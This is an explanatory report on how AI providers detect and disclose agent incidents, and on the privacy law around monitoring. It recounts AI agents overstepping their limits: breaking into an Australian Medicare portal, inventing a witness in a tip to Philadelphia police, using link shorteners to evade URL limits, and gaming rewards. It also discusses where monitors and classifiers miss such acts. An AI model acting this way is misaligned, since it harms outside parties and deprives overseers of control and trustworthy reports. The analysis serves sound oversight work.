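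A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning would have had more trouble with the January case than with Opus 4.7, which had written down that its target was real. The January model considered that its target might belong to an unrelated party in only 1 percent of its blocks of reasoning, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It mostly wrote as if nothing was wrong, so a monitor would have needed independent evidence, such as a list of the machines that belonged to the test.

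A correct flag doesn't help if someone dismisses it. While reviewing training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes rejected automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It caught another training problem sooner. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards and addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and it discarded three days of training. Both cases concern behaviour inside the company, where Anthropic could see everything and had time to examine it.

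### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's search turned up an intrusion into Australian government systems. An internal agent, running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been researching medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

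Documents released to the Australian parliament make it possible to follow the case almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives these dates, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs |
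| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

Detection therefore took up to eight weeks, and notification another four. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's account, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agency needed to know about the flaw straight away, even though a complete report is more useful than a hasty one. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the agency dealt with it in September, and OpenAI had known about it for about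 a month before telling the agency.

The agency's own defences didn't detect the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and set a timetable for publishing cases. It would publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to news reports that reached the minister's staff.

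### A false tip about a homicide

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described the homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

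Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive. It hadn't barred the model from submitting forms, according to the company's report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. An action classifier that checked only for the prohibited actions might well have allowed the false tip. To stop it, the classifier would have had to recognise that the form was real, that police might act on it and that the witness didn't exist.

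Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, during a retrospective check of a wider set of records, according to the Czech news report *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (Centrum.cz, 2026). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. An ordinary spam filter had prevented the harm by keeping the tip from reaching an investigator, and nobody had known that an AI model was involved.

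Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic later extended an internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

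The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In another, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real one. Agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic had limited the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks, but several models used link-shortening services to get around the limit while trying to finish ordinary work.

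Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can check this in only a few cases, because Anthropic named few of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. They can check the Philadelphia case because the police published their own statement. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four evaluation incidents independently, which should allow a better check than the misuse reports do.

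### The cases compared

In the table, detection means that the provider learned what its model or customer had done. The last column shows the time from detection until the provider told the victim.

| Case | What exposed it | Time to detection | Time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Provider, signal not published | Not published | Not published |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Provider noticed suspicious activity, then investigators | Not published | Within about 10 days |
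| Attack on a software company, reported September 2026 | Provider, signal unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Victim | 7 to 9 days | Victim already knew of the intrusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Later log search | 6 to 8 months | Unclear |
| Three other Claude evaluation incidents, 2026 | Later log search | Up to 16 weeks | 3 days for those it could reach |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Later log search | Up to 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
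| False homicide tip, July 2026 | Later log search | 72 days | 9 days |

None of the overreach cases in the table was discovered through a classifier running at the time. However, Anthropic had deliberately removed its usual classifiers from the tests in which the Claude evaluation incidents happened, and when a classifier blocks an action before it runs, there is no incident to report. The 2026 cases are therefore much better evidence about gaps in coverage than about how well classifiers work where providers use them.

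Only one victim, Hugging Face, was the quickest to notice the incident. It is a technology company that runs a large platform, and most organisations have fewer people watching their systems. Services Australia, the two companies that Anthropic reached and the Philadelphia police all learned of the incidents from the provider.

### Incidents that leave no report

An incident enters this record only if someone detects it, traces it to an AI model and makes it public. The cases above therefore probably overrepresent harm that is conspicuous, leaves complete logs or resembles something a company already looks for. Anthropic's July search, for example, looked for cybersecurity tests that had reached the internet. The false tip was already five days old when that search began, but it came from a different kind of task, in which Claude was supposed to be on the web.

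Detection delays are probably also longer than the known cases suggest, because the incidents that take longest to find are still missing from the data. In late July, the longest known delay at Anthropic was about 16 weeks. By September, the company had found the January case, which roughly doubled that figure.

The searches also can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but those runs were attempts to make a model attack something, in environments where it might have had internet access. The wider search found only one more incident in hundreds of millions of transcripts. That is too many for people to read, so the search must have depended on automated screening, which can miss incidents. Companies that search more thoroughly will also report more incidents. The cluster of disclosures after July 2026 partly reflects the searches that began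 that month, and a provider that has disclosed nothing may not have looked.

There are signs that the searches have missed some incidents. Transluce, an outside research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Anthropic found that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its classifiers for biological weapons. These were conversations, not agents at work, but the company said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its assessment of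 the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

Overreach by customers' agents is the least documented kind of incident. In the 2026 cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were searching logs of their own tests and internal work, which they could keep and reread. If a customer's agent had sent the same false tip, the provider might have held only part of the session, or none of it if the contract required it to delete the traffic. The tip would have gone to the police's spam folder, and the customer might not have noticed that the agent had sent it.

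## What monitoring requires providers to store and who can read it

To review an agent's work over days or weeks, a provider needs a record of it. That record can reveal much more than an ordinary chat, where people mostly choose what they type, because an agent that works from screenshots sends images of the whole screen, including anything else open on it.

Suppose the developer of the online shop asks an agent to find out why refunds are failing. The agent opens the order page and takes a screenshot that shows the names, addresses and purchases of 50 customers. It reads a settings file containing the password for the payment service. Then it searches the support inbox, where one customer says she needs her money back because she is in hospital. The harness sends all of this to the provider, and because each request repeats earlier messages, it may send the same screenshot many times.

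The shop's customers, unlike the developer, didn't accept the provider's terms, and they probably don't know that an agent has read their messages. They would also have trouble asking the provider to delete their data, because it holds the data under the shop's account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and OpenAI's developer documentation set different rules for different customers, products and models, but neither sets a separate retention period for people who only appear on a customer's screen. Those people depend on the shop's choices and on whatever rights data protection law gives them.

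The password also makes the provider's monitoring records worth stealing, because a thief could use the password until somebody changed it.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and replies after processing them. Without it, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. Customers that OpenAI approves can have their content left out of the logs.

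Zero data retention agreements still allow some storage. Under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. Some features also need storage to work. OpenAI's interface for hosted agents, for example, keeps data until the customer deletes it and isn't eligible for zero data retention. If an agent sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply.

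A provider can still run classifiers during a session under zero data retention. Because the harness usually resends the history, a classifier can often judge most of a task, but the provider loses the ability to connect separate tasks. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

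Classifier scores alone would not expose a click farm, so the provider needs to keep either some of the content or a summary detailed enough to be sensitive too.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and replies for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models of similar ability. The rule applied on every platform that offered these models. A business with a zero data retention agreement could keep that agreement for other models, but had to accept storage to use these.

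By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. But it considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

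The objections to data retention were largely practical. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update contracts. Many companies also work under rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer may have no right to read them. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

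The reason for a 30-day retention period is also unclear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for a "meaningful period" without showing that detection required 30 days. Thirty days of logs would cover the thief in Anthropic's September report who used a stolen key for about three weeks, but not an attacker who waited five weeks between steps, unless a classifier had flagged the earlier step.

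On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention. The rollout began in September, according to ixbt.com's Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов* (2026).

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, which left it without a record it had called essential. It may have considered these customers unlikely attackers, but attackers still had reason to steal their keys.

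Anthropic still requires customers to keep 30 days of prompts and replies, but they can now keep them in their own cloud storage, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The public beta of this option opened on 23 November. CX Today's headline overstates the change by suggesting that Anthropic dropped the requirement.

### One flagged session in both systems

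Suppose the online shop has grown into a large company that qualifies for either system, and one of its employees is planning to break into a delivery firm. He uses an agent in three sessions, each of which could pass for research. On Monday he asks about weaknesses in the firm's software, on Wednesday about remote-access tools, and on Friday about which of those tools security software tends to miss.

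With OpenAI's system, in the version for zero data retention, this is what would happen:

1. The usual checks examine each exchange and find nothing.
2. The prompts and replies go into storage that the shop controls.
3. An automated system examines Friday's session together with the earlier ones and raises an alert.
4. The shop receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
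5. OpenAI decides whether to take enforcement action.
6. The shop can investigate in its own systems. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to share the relevant content with OpenAI.

Anthropic's system starts in much the same way. The shop stores the record in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic keeps its temporary copies only briefly. The cloud service then runs Anthropic's software on the stored data, in what Metz describes as occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a Safety Case contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or replies. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the transcripts. The shop's security team reviews them and has seven days to respond.

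| | OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Storage the customer controls | The customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer controls access | The customer |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews the content | The customer | The customer |
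| Who can suspend access | OpenAI decides on enforcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| How to appeal | The customer can share content with OpenAI | Not stated in the announcement |

According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's documentation describes safety records that may include the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. This is hard to reconcile with a security team reviewing the flagged transcripts. The team may use the identifiers to find the same sessions in the customer's ordinary logs. If so, a customer that kept no such logs would have no way to check an alert.

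Who runs the monitor also depends on where the customer buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

Neither system covers everything an agent might do. Anthropic's system excludes containers for running code, files that customers upload through a separate interface, and session data from Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service. OpenAI excludes its hosted agents from both zero data retention and the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI itself stores the content. Businesses may therefore lack these protections for some agents that can access their most sensitive files.

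### OpenAI's white paper and its reserved powers

OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September. By late November its developer documentation cited an appendix of that paper, so the paper evidently exists. A white paper only describes a design, so customers need other proof that the running system matches it.

The documentation also shows that zero data retention is not unconditional. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. The alternatives differ in what OpenAI keeps and whether its staff can read it:

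| Arrangement | Content OpenAI keeps for monitoring | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, with or without Private Safety Processing | None | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". All three arrangements have an exception for suspected child abuse images.

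### What Private Inference adds

Private Safety Processing protects the record that remains after the model has replied. While the model is processing the prompt, OpenAI's computers still hold it in readable form. Private Inference is meant to hide the prompt from OpenAI at that stage too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed test on 25 November that uses confidential computing, which runs work inside an isolated hardware environment with controls that outsiders can verify. Ixbt.com compares it to Apple's handling of Siri requests in the cloud. OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, test customers, price or launch date, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

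If it works, customers won't have to rely as much on OpenAI's promises. One technique in this field is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. A customer can check that evidence before sending any data.

Monitoring becomes harder to maintain, though, because the classifiers also have to run inside the protected environment, and every update changes the software that customers have verified. A fix as fast as the one-day improvement to Operator's injection monitor would be possible only if customers could quickly check and accept the new version. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges of such designs (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

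### A customer that is itself the abuser

Anthropic's system works well against the shop's employee, because his employer has good reason to stop him. It works less well if the shop's managers ordered the break-in, because the people who review the Safety Case are then the culprits, or work for them, and can falsely report that the sessions were an authorised test. Repeated alerts of the same type might make Anthropic suspicious, but it couldn't open the transcripts to check.

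Seven days is also a long wait for an answer, given that agents took only about 34 hours to carry out the attack on a software company described in Anthropic's September report.

Both companies offer these systems only to eligible customers, which should keep out most criminals, such as click farm operators. Eligibility is a weaker safeguard when a customer resells access to its own users. Anthropic's announcement includes endorsements from Cognition and Factory, which sell coding agents to other businesses. If one of their users misused an agent, Cognition or Factory would presumably receive the alert. That is better than alerting the abuser, but the reseller may know little more about the user than Anthropic does.

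OpenAI has a stronger position here because it still makes the enforcement decisions and can switch a customer it suspects to Safety Retention. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, and a guilty customer could then behave well or leave.

### A false flag that the provider cannot inspect

Suppose the three sessions came from the shop's security team, and the delivery firm had hired the shop to test the firm's software. OpenAI would receive an alert for a possible cyberattack and have to decide whether to suspend the account without seeing the permission in the transcript.

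The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle such errors when it previewed the system. The customer can appeal, but its best evidence is usually the content it chose zero data retention to protect. A law firm might not be allowed to share that content. It could offer a signed statement from its client instead, but a criminal could forge one.

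Anthropic sends the alert to the people most likely to know whether the work was authorized. The customer then has to staff the alert queue. Neither company has published the precision of its alerts. If most are false, the customer's team may start closing them without reading them.

The provider also loses a way to learn from mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. In the new system, it must rely on the customer's verdict instead, and it doesn't train its classifiers on the content. OpenAI may never learn that an alert was wrong unless the customer tells it.

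### A stolen account

The customer's help matters most when someone has stolen its API key. The customer knows what its employees and agents were supposed to do, so it can recognise the thief's sessions more easily than the provider can, and then replace the key. Anthropic says its automated systems look for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

A stolen key that only allows requests to the model does not necessarily give the thief access to the stored record. But if he has also taken over the shop's cloud account, he may be able to delete the alerts before anyone reads them.

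If a thief uses keys from ten companies, each company stores only a tenth of the attack in its own record, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule partly to compare activity across accounts. It didn't say in its announcement whether the new system can compare content from different customers or only the alerts.

### Suspected child abuse images

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The company scans the images and files that customers send, including screenshots from its computer use tool. If a classifier detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention.

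A false positive can therefore expose private material to a human reviewer even when a contract otherwise prevents it. With an agent, the image may be a screenshot of a whole desktop. If a doctor's agent opens a medical photograph of a child and the classifier wrongly flags it, the reviewer might also see the patient's name and the messages in the next window.

### What ordinary consumers get

Individuals have fewer choices. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for users on its Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already kept their prompts and replies. A separate policy sets how long it keeps them, so the 30-day limit may not apply.

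What Anthropic stores can depend entirely on the account a developer signs in with. The consumer rules apply when a developer uses Claude Code through a Pro account. If the developer uses a qualified enterprise account with zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store the same session after returning the reply, except where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. Ordinary enterprise plans don't include zero data retention, so Anthropic has to enable it separately.

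The promises that no employee will read the content also come only with particular business arrangements, so consumers can't rely on them. If OpenAI takes enforcement action, it "may notify" the user and give its reasons, according to its content moderation page. The user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI may reassess the decision.

An appeal may be simpler for consumers because the provider may already have the conversation. Other people whose information appears on the user's screen have less control over what the provider keeps. If a consumer's agent takes a screenshot that includes a friend's message, the provider may keep it under settings that the friend didn't choose and can't change.

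## Who oversees the monitors, and under what rules

A provider usually writes the rules that its classifiers enforce, measures their errors and decides appeals. Laws on data protection, communications and AI constrain the provider in some respects, but most were not written with agents in mind.

### Who decides what counts as harm

The provider sets the monitoring rules for most of what an agent does. The main AI laws deal with the most serious risks and leave the choice of monitoring method to the developer.

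The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against attack, and track and report serious incidents. It doesn't mention classifiers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

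OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both laws. Its definition of severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, and it lists classifiers and human review among the tools OpenAI uses after launch. A click farm or a deleted folder of orders falls far below that threshold, so whether it counts as harm depends on the provider's own usage policy.

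The same laws require developers to report some incidents:

| Law | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
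| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new state office | 72 hours |

The deadlines in days and hours start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors poorly also reports late. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to keep track of incidents, which should discourage this, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly they must look for them. California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. An intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal, which injured nobody, probably wouldn't qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that indicated a catastrophic risk.

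### When flagged activity goes to the police

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. How far the Act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled, partly because some of its protection depends on what the provider's terms allow the provider to do with the contents.

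The act's emergency exception allows, but doesn't require, a provider to give the authorities a conversation if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception is a poor fit for many agent cases, since an agent that steals a company's data rarely puts anyone's life in danger. In those cases, the provider would need another ground, such as protecting its own rights or property, or the police would need a warrant.

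OpenAI had a similar policy in 2025, under which it reported an account only if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). That threshold is now central to a dispute in Canada, though the dispute concerns chat rather than an agent.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged managers to warn the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. The managers decided the account didn't meet the threshold for doing so. OpenAI has said that reporting people too readily raises privacy concerns and can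 cause distress when police arrive unannounced. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

The detection system worked, and the dispute is about what OpenAI did with the result. Van Rootselaar also got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

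OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users. It told Canada's AI minister in a letter that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, it would report the account it banned in 2025. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the national police.

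In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have alerted the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (CityNews, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*), and it has lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). These disputes do not establish that a report to the police would have prevented the attack.

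*Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) argues that a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that the public can't judge a reporting threshold it isn't allowed to see. An article on michaelgeist.ca (2026) proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make each year. Publishing the standards would let outsiders criticise them before a tragedy as well as after one, but it would also show a careful attacker what to avoid saying.

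Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have protocols for crises involving violence. It was still before Parliament in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill defines a chatbot partly by its conversational format and its ability to simulate a lasting human relationship. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concludes that an assistant open only to an organisation's own staff would probably fall outside it. Many workplace agents would therefore not be covered by the bill, which responds to a case involving a chatbot.

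An agent's record shows purchases and searches as well as words, which could make it easier to decide whether to call the police. The record could also mislead, because an order for fertiliser and fuel might look like bomb-making when the agent is working for a farmer.

### Where the duty to monitor meets the duty to keep less data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data. For safety monitoring, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests". The provider must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as examples. A provider can probably justify an automated scan that keeps only what it flags, but storing everything for a month is harder to justify.

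The provider also has to consider people who never used the agent. For example, the message from the shop's customer in hospital contains health data. Processing it needs an additional justification under Article 9, which doesn't list legitimate interests as one. The customer can hardly have given explicit consent to an AI company she didn't know was involved.

Article 5 adds the principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. A provider can still keep logs, but it must be able to show why it needs them. Anthropic has not explained why detection requires exactly 30 days of records, and this could be a legal weakness as well as a commercial one.

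The AI Act, however, gives providers a reason to keep records longer, because they can't track incidents in records they have deleted. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it might never have learned of the false homicide tip, which it found after 72 days. A provider can reduce the conflict by keeping flagged sessions longer than others, but that might not have helped in this case, because nothing had flagged the tip.

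Canadian regulators have asked for both limited data collection and robust measures against harmful uses. In May 2026, four of them found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Their investigation concerned training data, not monitoring, but Mondaq's *OpenAI Investigation Highlights The Need For Privacy Law Reform In Canada* lists both demands among its lessons. One of the four was British Columbia's privacy commissioner, whose office is now demanding the Tumbler Ridge documents.

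### Who checks the error rates

None of the AI laws in the table requires a provider to publish the false positive and false negative rates of its classifiers. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit. The EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, but only of the largest online platforms and search engines. It's unclear whether an agent that a business reaches through an API counts as either.

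Government testers have examined some safeguards directly, at the companies' invitation. In September 2025, OpenAI described how a US government centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a prompt injection, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, after receiving access that outsiders normally lack, including to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. This account comes from OpenAI itself. Such tests can reveal what a monitor misses, but they don't measure how many honest users it blocks.

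On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that their document uses "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because of an executive order on terminology.

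The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The definition therefore covers much overreach, but not misuse or prompt injection.

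Much of the advice is about the monitors. Developers should watch the model, the harness, the machine it runs on and the network, and keep the logs where the agent can't change them. They should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, people and models from a different family should check the main facts. Before restarting, developers should confirm that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

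The guidance also recommends independent external auditors. It recommends that developers voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could give them force in lawsuits and contracts. They also advise companies to work out before an incident how to reconcile the recommendation to preserve reasoning traces and rejected tool calls with their duties to minimise data.

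In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's guidance is written for AI developers, although about half of the known incidents reached an outside party. The co-founder counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates the true number at more than 80. The guidance tells developers to notify affected organisations, but gives those organisations little help with finding an intrusion on their own. Its list of layers to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems, even though those systems produce evidence that the agent didn't write.

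Late notification makes this worse. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to the same article. Many organisations keep their access logs for only 90 days. A victim with 90-day logs would have had six days to save the evidence in the first case and would probably have lost it in the second. Mitiga has a commercial interest in better logging, but that doesn't affect this calculation.

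NIST plans further guidance on logging and may add a part on misuse and malfunction to its main incident manual, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What a wrongly flagged person can do

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that a freelancer needs for work might meet that threshold, but blocking a shell command probably doesn't. The article allows some of these decisions, for instance where a contract makes them necessary, but the person can then ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the result.

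Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily exempt a provider from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a ban may still count as automated if staff approve whatever the classifier recommends.

Only individuals have these rights. If the online shop is a company, it can't use Article 22 when a provider closes its account and has to rely on its contract instead. Individuals in the United States are mostly in the same position, because no general federal law gives them an equivalent right. Their practical remedy is the provider's own appeal process, which sometimes reverses bans.

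A provider can restore an account it suspended by mistake, but a mistaken report to the police is harder to correct. The person may not know that the provider made one, and the provider can't undo a police visit.

### When the flag goes to an employer

Some systems send alerts to the customer, so an employee may first hear of a flag from their employer. The GDPR requires the employer to tell staff beforehand what data it collects about them, why, how long it keeps it and who receives it. Employees' consent is rarely a valid legal basis for monitoring, because few can freely refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the national courts had failed to protect a worker whose employer read his messages, partly because they hadn't established whether he had been warned. In Germany, an employer with a works council must give it a say before introducing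 technology that can monitor staff.

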